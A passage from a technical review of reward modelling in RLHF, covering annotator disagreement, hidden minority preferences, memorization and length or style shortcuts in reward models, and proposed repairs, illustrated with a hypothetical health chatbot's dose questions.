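When dose questions make up 1% of the data, learning the exception raises overall accuracy by only a third as much as doubling the data did in *WebGPT*. More data could therefore clearly improve a developer's model while the model still prefers the wrong answer on every dose question.

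The loss is also hard to detect in an ordinary test. Nakano and colleagues set aside 5,500 comparisons for evaluation. With that many, chance typically moves a measured accuracy of 80% by about half a point, which is nearly as much as missing the exception would lower it. But a developer who looked separately at the 55 comparisons about doses would easily notice an accuracy of 20% instead of 80%.

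Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels at random, and in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. But its predictions became much less confident. In the health chatbot's data, the same error rate would turn an 80–20 split into 62–38 and reduce the score gap from 1.39 to 0.49. The model would still rank the answers correctly, but the policy would gain much less reward for following the preference.

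The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on two datasets in which 15% of users had uncommon preferences:

| Dataset | All users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 83.2% | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| DSP | 71.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |

On DSP, the model did worse than guessing for the minority, usually predicting the opposite of what those users wanted. The researchers adapted both datasets to make the imbalance clear, so the figures show how much an average can hide but don't establish how large the gap usually is.

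One partial remedy is to average accuracy across groups, weighting each group equally. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.21% by this method for its reward model, almost the same as the ordinary average of 65.32%. This is reassuring, but an equal average can still hide low accuracy on one group if accuracy on the others is high. The smallest group had only 18 samples, so chance alone could easily move its accuracy by 11 points.

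Evidence is mixed on whether reward models with better benchmark scores are also fairer. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that all eight of the leading reward models it examined scored demographic groups differently, but the best performers were fairer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a high benchmark score didn't guarantee less social bias. A developer would therefore need to measure bias separately.

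### Accuracy on the common pattern and the exceptions

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy on a common pattern and on its exceptions changes with the amount of data. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using users' votes as preferences. The longer answer usually won, so they tested pairs where it did separately from pairs where the shorter answer won.

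Very early in training, the reward model was right in 82% of cases where the longer answer won, but only 57% of cases where the shorter one won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. At first, the models relied on length even more than the voters' choices justified, but they relied on it less as data and model size increased.

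This agrees with the account that a model learns a simple rule first and the exceptions later. It also shows that a model can learn exceptions without getting worse at the common pattern. But these exceptions occurred throughout the data, so each larger dataset contained many more of them. A preference about medicine doses might appear only a few times, and most developers have far fewer than 15 million pairs. Forum votes also combine the choices of many people, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned what a minority of voters wanted.

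Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of scale depended on the type of test. With more data, models of every size got better at detecting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest improved on none of the tests. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help at any size. This may be partly because more data weakened the models' preference for long, heavily formatted answers, which some of the human and AI judges in those tests liked. More votes from one population may not help a model predict another population's preferences.

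Training on forum votes before human comparisons helped more when the comparisons were scarce. With about 7,000 human comparisons, it raised the largest model's accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. The gains were smaller on votes from Arena users, where accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.7% with the smaller dataset.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested image recognition on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could suggest the right answer or the wrong one. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues were helpful, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. More training data, by contrast, was associated with better accuracy in all the subgroups. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context suggests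 the right answer. The models may have differed in other ways, so the correlations don't prove that size or data caused the differences in accuracy.

However, adding examples of a subgroup doesn't always improve accuracy on it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) kept the total amount of data fixed and changed each subgroup's share. It proposes that a larger share helps most when the model's internal representation clearly separates the subgroups. If this also holds for reward models, the health chatbot's developer could check how well the model separates dose questions from other questions before paying for more comparisons about doses.

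## Studies of annotators: how much disagreement is noise

On the health chatbot's ordinary questions, 20% of votes went to the detailed answer. Those votes could be careless clicks, or they could come from a minority who consistently prefer detail. To tell which, we need evidence on how often real annotators disagree, what they disagree about, and whether they would choose the same answer again.

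### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could report a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers used the full set.

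They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% and 15% of pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten types, which fall into four classes:

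| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
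| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause, so the health chatbot's choice between brief and detailed answers is fairly typical. In one unclear task, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators could prefer different answers here without differing in their values. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both be right.

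Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They inferred the causes from the text of the answers, without asking the annotators. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so we would need to know how often length also stands out in pairs that annotators agree on. Even where length was the reason, someone without a firm view might choose the longer answer one time and the shorter one the next. The classification is also somewhat subjective. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, at just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

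### How reward models score contested pairs

The same researchers tested whether reward models can detect contested pairs. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset, using either the majority's label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs. A model that had learned where people disagree would give similar scores to the two answers in a contested pair.

The models' scores for two answers differed by about as much when annotators disagreed on which was better as when they agreed. For example, one model was trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.34 points when they significantly preferred opposite answers. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average difference was 0.86 points.

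The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen strongly contested pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would give 50%. Every model that used a single score got between 40% and 49%, including two large public reward models.

Training on every label made almost no difference to the gaps for contested pairs, although it should have narrowed them. The answers contain some clues about disagreement, since a model that predicted a range of scores reached about 62% on MultiPref. But that model also learned from how strongly annotators felt, so predicting a range may not explain all of that result.

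### Two datasets that record who answered

PRISM and Community Alignment both record which judgments came from the same person, along with details such as age and gender.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

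Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries to balance participation across the world's regions. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held about six conversations each, two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

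The popularity of the 21 models varied by group and subject. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. However, rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people varied so much that chance may explain part of the regional differences.

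The researchers also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American was better off than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white Americans were worse off.

In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. But participants asked different questions, and a model can answer one well and another badly, so even people with identical tastes would sometimes have chosen different models. Comparing people who asked nearly the same question avoids much of this problem. The researchers found groups of such conversations, including one about whether God exists with seven religious and seven non-religious participants, and people's preferences still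 differed.

PRISM isn't a good guide to how often people disagree in everyday use, because its researchers deliberately sought out controversy. It also provides little evidence about answer length, the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, because the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset to collect more judgments from each person and have more people judge each prompt. They hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators repeatedly chose the best of four responses and explained their choice in 44% of cases.

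The researchers also made the responses more varied. A user who writes about a loss may want religious comfort, but the labels can't show this preference if all four responses are secular. In tests on everyday prompts, sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised this rate to 60%.

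In a separate survey, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in all, and showed them responses written to express contrasting values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality would be a poor substitute for asking individuals. But some of this variation must be chance, because each person saw only 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven tested any one contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, people choosing at random would fall more than 0.15 from the middle about a third of the time.

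The effects of recruitment can also be mistaken for differences between groups. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined a balanced English-language part of Community Alignment and found that nearly all annotators with no more than a secondary education came from a second round of hiring, which aimed to include more such people. If their choices differ from everyone else's, the reason might be education or anything else that changed between the two rounds.

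### What a majority vote discards

If 80% of people prefer the brief answer and a developer keeps only the majority verdict of three annotators on each pair, the brief answer wins about 90% of the verdicts. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn a score gap of 2.15, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from the individual votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was also more confident, giving its chosen answer an average 79% chance of winning on pairs that annotators agreed about, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label.

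Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked more closely at the effect on minority labels in hate-speech detection. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained classifiers rather than a reward model to predict these labels, and they acknowledge that extending their results to RLHF is a hypothesis.

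Annotators disagreed on 49% of the training posts. When two annotators outvote one, majority voting discards a third of that post's labels, or roughly one label in six across the dataset. On 43% of the 950 test posts with disagreement, annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that people set the threshold for hatred differently, and that majority voting silences those who are outvoted.

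A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on but only 58% of the others. Training on the proportions of the votes gave almost the same result. Giving each of 106 annotators a separate output and averaging the outputs lowered accuracy on contested posts to 55%. But it also lowered the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers from 71% to 50% for posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

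The low accuracy on contested posts may be due more to the labels than to the classifiers. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40% offensive. Among panels of three that split two to one, the majority would say "hateful" only 60% of the time. Even a classifier that always predicted the population's majority label would therefore match the panel's verdict on just 60% of such posts, close to the 58% that the researchers measured.

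To check whether the disagreements came from careless reading, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. In 58% of cases where one annotator chose "hateful" and another "offensive", the words both had highlighted made up more than half of all the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Most of these annotators had probably read the post. But a person can read a post carefully, notice the same insult each time, and still call it hateful one day and offensive the next. The researchers say that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise, because a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

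### How often people contradict themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, then changed their answers when asked again. They accept that people can have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, but expect less stability on unfamiliar questions or questions about values.

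Some participants in PRISM rated similar exchanges more than once, which allows a partial test of how much disagreement is noise. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

However, the 20% figure isn't a rate of self-contradiction. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, so in the other 71 the person may have had a good reason to change the rating. Participants also saw several models' opening responses together, and may have rated each partly by comparison with the rest. A person could then rate the same greeting higher beside three bad ones than beside three better ones, without any change in their order of preference.

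Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, four a mistake about the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. Since they selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers don't show how common inconsistency is.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful different requests are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency wouldn't average out. Removing these annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But it might also remove a real minority with more permissive views, because the filter doesn't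 separate them from unreliable annotators.

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices:

| First choice | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
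| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The remaining 32% includes cases where the person switched to "about the same", so the rate of complete reversals may be lower. With only 75 comparisons, chance could move the 68% by about 10 points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from just ten people. Every pair contrasted an answer that used personal information with one that didn't, which may be an unusually hard choice.

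Still, the figure shows how much of the disagreement could be noise. People who choose the brief answer at random 80% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of the pairs they judge twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Inconsistency of this size could produce the health chatbot's entire 80–20 split even if no minority wanted detail. Four such annotators would fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% that were contested in MultiPref. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref allowed ties and the researchers left out pairs with only slight preferences. But a high rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that people have different preferences.

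People are more consistent at some tasks than at others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who judged the similarity of two responses changed their ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw the pair again in reverse order. Moral choices seem less stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had people decide which patient should receive a kidney and repeated some of the choices across ten sessions. It found enough instability to warn that AI tools built on such answers could misrepresent people's values.

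Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness may not fully explain it. Hesitation may also contribute. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of responses. Those who disagreed with others were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two, whereas those who agreed were more likely to have reread the text. The study found no general tendency to pick the first or second response, so indecision probably didn't favour either side.

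Asking annotators for their reasons may not settle whether a disagreement is noise. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped the recorded choices of 50 participants, who failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials. Some then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they evidently had some preference when they made it. The experiment shows that people are poor at checking their own labels, but not how often they would choose differently a second time.

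### Differences that noise can't explain

Comparing large groups can reveal real differences without asking anyone the same question twice. Random errors don't favour one model among young people and another among old people, so they largely cancel out when thousands take part. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

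This is good evidence that not all disagreement is noise, but the disagreement might come from differences in conversation topic rather than taste. Participants chose their own topics, and in PRISM older people talked more about elections and travel. Group averages also miss differences between people of the same age, such as a preference for detailed answers held by a minority in every age group.

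Petrova and colleagues also let participants declare a tie. Participants did so in 10% of judgments about which model was better overall, but in 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. If the researchers had forced a choice, a developer could easily have mistaken many of those ties for deep disagreement about safety.

Community Alignment would be a good dataset for collecting the repeated answers that Saravanan and colleagues require, because it already has at least ten people's choices on each of 2,582 prompts. If one annotator per prompt chose again from the same four responses a few weeks later, the developer could estimate how often annotators contradict themselves overall to within about two percentage points.

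## Tests of trained reward models: which judgments they miss

A trained reward model can do well on average and still always get some kinds of comparisons wrong. Researchers look for these errors by retraining a model without certain comparisons, or by changing the request or one feature of an answer and checking whether the scores change as people's preferences do.

### Retraining with and without a comparison

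When a reward model gets a comparison right, it may have learned a rule that covers the case, or it may have memorized the label. Verhoeven and colleagues separated the two by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. For every comparison they calculated

memorization = average probability of the person's choice after training on the comparison − average probability without training on it.

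If the two averages are 95% and 90%, the model would have got the comparison right anyway, and the memorization score is only 0.05. If they are 90% and 30%, the model had to memorize the label, and the score is 0.60.

The researchers left out all of a user's comparisons together, so the model couldn't learn a person's tastes from that person's other choices. They ran the experiment on PRISM, in which 21 language models wrote the answers, and on the English part of Community Alignment, in which one model wrote them all. The reward model was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2. To find out which comparisons the model had to memorize, the researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as its length and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict the memorization scores from the differences between the two answers and information about the users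 and the models.

Most comparisons needed little memorizing. In both datasets, one of the best predictors of memorization was how clearly people preferred one answer. Training on a clear-cut comparison made the reward model much more confident about it, but the model was hardly better at recognizing clear-cut cases it hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of memory, because an ideal model would handle easy cases with general rules and memorize only the difficult ones.

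The training method may explain part of this result for PRISM, where the loss included a term based on how strongly the person preferred the answer. But the pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss doesn't obviously explain it either, because improving the prediction on a hard case can lower the loss more than improving it on an easy one. Raising a predicted probability from 30% to 50% lowers the loss by 0.51, whereas raising one from 90% to 99% lowers it by 0.10. Perhaps the model still gets hard cases wrong because people disagree about them, and their labels push its weights in opposite directions.

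### Shortcuts in the two datasets

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward model never received this information, but it could pick up each system's style. Its average scores ranked the 21 systems in nearly the same order as people's ratings did. It did badly on unseen comparisons where someone had chosen an answer from a less popular system, and it had to memorize similar cases in the training data. Favouring the popular systems is a sensible guess within PRISM, but it won't help in comparing two answers from the same system, or answers from a system that didn't exist when the data was collected.

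In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with no more than a secondary education, who made up about 14% of the sample. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them joined in a second wave of hiring, so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized an artifact of how the dataset was built.

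Alternatively, the model may have memorized the second wave's labels one by one without learning what distinguished these users. Each run left out only about a fifth of the users, so most of the second wave was still in the training data. If the model had learned what distinguished them, it should have predicted the choices of the few who were left out. The same thing would happen if people in the second wave had clicked less carefully, because a model can memorize random clicks but can't predict new ones. Repeating some of their questions would help to show whether they did.

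On unseen comparisons in general, the reward model relied on length and compliance. It did well when the person had chosen the longer or more complex answer, or the one that did what the user asked. It had to memorize cases where the person preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the comparisons with the highest memorization scores typically had brief winning answers, some only one word long.

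The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger, three-billion-parameter model. The memorization scores of individual comparisons correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and mostly the same features predicted them. The larger model memorized slightly more and was hardly any better on unseen comparisons. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one tiny model, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend them to models with more than ten billion parameters.

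The researchers also trained for longer than a developer normally would, making three passes through the comparisons to study memorization. Accuracy on held-out data was highest after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. Stopping after one pass would reduce memorization, but not necessarily reliance on length. In the *WorldPM* experiment on forum votes, that reliance was strongest at the start of training.

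### The same answers under different requests

A person's choice of a one-word answer may reflect a personal taste that no model could predict from the text. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by making the request determine which answer is best.

The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote the four answers in each set to the same existing prompt, in styles that differed clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. In one set, all four answers explain armed robbery. A lawyer drafting documents needs the short, formal one, while someone running a safety workshop for teenagers needs the long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether a reward model's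 ranking depends on the wording.

This design directly tests conditional preferences. A reward model that always prefers formal answers will rank a formal and a casual answer correctly when the prompt calls for the formal one, and incorrectly when it calls for the casual one. Any model that ignores the prompt therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs right, and picks the best of the four answers 25% of the time.

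Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting different ways of using the same language model separately. They included both scoring and generative models.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (scoring) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranks all four answers (generative) | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
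| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, judges whether each answer is good (generative) | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, rates each answer from 1 to 10 (generative) | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Any model that ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Even the best models' accuracy was closer to that of a model that ignores the prompt than to 100%. An accuracy of 70% means that the model correctly reversed its preference in at least 40% of cases when the prompt changed to favour the other answer. One older scoring model, RM-Mistral-7B, got 50.01% of pairs right and picked the best answer 25.15% of the time, almost exactly what a model that ignores the prompt would achieve.

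The best of the scoring models matched the best generative model in accuracy and was far more consistent across paraphrases. But the test may account for part of this difference. Some generative models rank four answers together and see them in a random order each time, so a ranking could change because of the order rather than the wording. Others rate answers from 1 to 10 and often produce ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. This probably explains why some of them scored below 50%. Consistency is also worth little without accuracy, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

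Model size is evidently not the only limit. The 235-billion-parameter model did only 3 points better on pairs than the best method using a 7-billion-parameter model, and no better than an 8-billion-parameter scoring model. However, language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the sets. Without human choices to compare with, it isn't clear how close to 100% a perfect judge would score.

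Reward models can misjudge responses even when the criterion is stated outright. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that models were much less accurate when a stated criterion conflicted with their usual preference.

### Changing one feature of an answer

Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model that favours them isn't necessarily responding to length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used edited answers to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

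Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Disagreement was most common for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and least common for list formatting, at about 13%. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred it, so a strong preference for a surface feature isn't always a mistake.

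Some of the 39.4% must come from noise in the human verdicts, since panels of three are as unreliable here as they were for the hate-speech labels. But noise alone can't explain conflict rates above 50%, because random guessing would do better.

All four models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, which contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. People had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it, and the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one had it. The slight preference for jargon in the data may have become much stronger in the models.

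Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple class of policies trained directly on comparisons, and find that these policies come to rely on irrelevant features even with unlimited data. This can happen because winning answers contain more of the feature on average, or because the feature tends to accompany something people value. They propose adding ties to the training data. For example, two equally good answers of different lengths, labelled as a tie, would teach a model that length alone doesn't matter.

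### Repairs that replace one general rule with another

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tried to repair the reward models with counterexamples. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had a language model add the feature to the losing answer, and still labeled the other answer the winner. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, reduced conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

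The average combines decreases for three features with increases for two. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not been overusing those last two features, so the counterexamples made them avoid the features too much.

This kind of repair could also damage a conditional preference. The edited answer loses in every counterexample, so the model learns to penalise the feature everywhere. If the health chatbot's developer used this repair to remove a bias towards long answers, the model might learn to give brief answers higher scores on dose questions too. A safer set of counterexamples would include dose questions on which the more detailed answer wins.

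Penalizing the correlation between a feature and the reward has a similar drawback. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) used such a penalty to bring the correlations with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases reward models, their model's average score was slightly higher than those of the other models they compared. But on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, it chose the better answer only 46.9% of the time. In the health chatbot's data, people do prefer brief answers to most questions, so a correct reward model's scores should correlate with brevity. Forcing that correlation to zero would remove a real preference along with any bias.

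Another repair changes only the last layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, identify the direction in the model's internal representation that varies with a feature such as length, and reduce the weight that the last layer gives to it. They tested this on votes from Arena in which people's choices went against style:

| Reward model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
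| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |

If the rest of the model had represented nothing useful about these answers, removing the bias would have brought accuracy to about 50%. InternLM2 scored well above that, so its last layer was evidently underusing relevant information the model had. The evidence for RM-Mistral is weaker, since most of its improvement only brought it up to the level of guessing. The method also allows a small loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons, up to a limit the developer sets.

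### Overfitting and underfitting at once

The same reward model can memorize labels, which looks like overfitting, and apply a crude rule about length, which looks like underfitting. Memorizing can be the reason it never learns a better rule.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in a simple classifier. One input always indicates the correct label but is slow to learn, while another is quick to learn but correct for only 90% of training examples. The classifier learns to use the quick input first. To lower its loss further, it must then fit the other 10% of examples, which forces it to learn the reliable input. But if each example also contains random details of its own, the classifier can use them to memorize the exceptions. Its training loss then falls to zero, which removes the pressure to learn the reliable input, so it fails on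 new examples where the quick input is wrong.

Larger models have more room to memorize. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, very few of which showed blond men. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong on new photographs. The largest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong on new photographs. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on rare groups. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better than smaller ones, so size was harmful only when the groups were unequal.

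These experiments used classifiers with correct labels, and reward models may behave differently. Still, the reward models in the memorization study showed both symptoms. Their accuracy on new comparisons fell as they memorized more, and they relied on length and compliance to judge those comparisons. The study can't show that a better rule was always available, because some of the people who chose the shorter answer may have had a personal reason or chosen carelessly, in which case there was no rule to learn. *RMGAP* is better evidence of a missed rule because its prompts contain the information a model needs.

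### Telling the faults apart

The usual check for underfitting, which is to test the model on its own training comparisons, can mislead a developer if the model has memorized the exceptions. For the health chatbot, where people chose the detailed answer to dose questions 80% of the time, the developer needs to look at both old and new comparisons about doses:

| What the model has learned | Accuracy on dose comparisons from training | Accuracy on new dose comparisons |
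|---|---|---|
| Brief answers are better | 20% | 20% |
| Brief answers are better, plus memorized labels | up to 100% | 20% |
| Detailed answers are better for doses | 80% | 80% |
| Detailed answers are better for doses, plus memorized labels | up to 100% | about 80% |

If accuracy is low on both training and held-out comparisons, a larger model or weaker regularization may help. If it is high only on the training comparisons, the same changes could make the problem worse by making it easier for the model to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding much of the majority data helped large networks more than giving rare groups extra weight did. But a developer who is already short of comparisons would then have even fewer to train on.

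The new comparisons should come from different users and, if possible, different language models. Otherwise a reward model can score well by recognizing familiar users' prompts or a familiar model's style. Public benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, and found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly identified the preferred answer in the safety part, while headings were a clue to it in the factuality part, so a high score on those parts doesn't prove that a model can judge safety or facts.

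Low accuracy on new comparisons could also mean that the labels are noisy or depend on who gave them. Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. On the celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. But in preference data, a model would also often get careless clicks wrong, so the method might give them extra weight. Before using it, a developer would want to ask some annotators the same questions again.

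To test for the conditional rule, the developer could keep a pair of answers fixed and change only the question. Both answers might explain how a medicine works and how much to take, one briefly and one in detail. The brief answer should usually score higher when the user asks what the medicine is for, and the detailed one when the user asks about the dose. A model that has only memorized its training labels will probably rank the two answers the same way both times. If it does, the developer can try retraining the last layer, as suggested earlier, and repeat the test with new answers. If the retrained model passes, it already represented the distinction but wasn't using it. If it fails, the representation may lack the distinction, or there may have been too few examples to train the last layer to use it.

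## Experiments with richer feedback

If the health chatbot's reward model fails that test because it has seen too few dose questions, its developer can buy more comparisons or try to learn more from each one. In theory, repeated questions, an option to abstain, rankings of three answers and response times can reveal distinctions that a single click does not show. The experiments below add other information to the label: what the user needs, how much the difference between answers matters, how good each answer is, or why one is better. These additions provide different kinds of information, so some results that seem to conflict are compatible.

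### Stating the context

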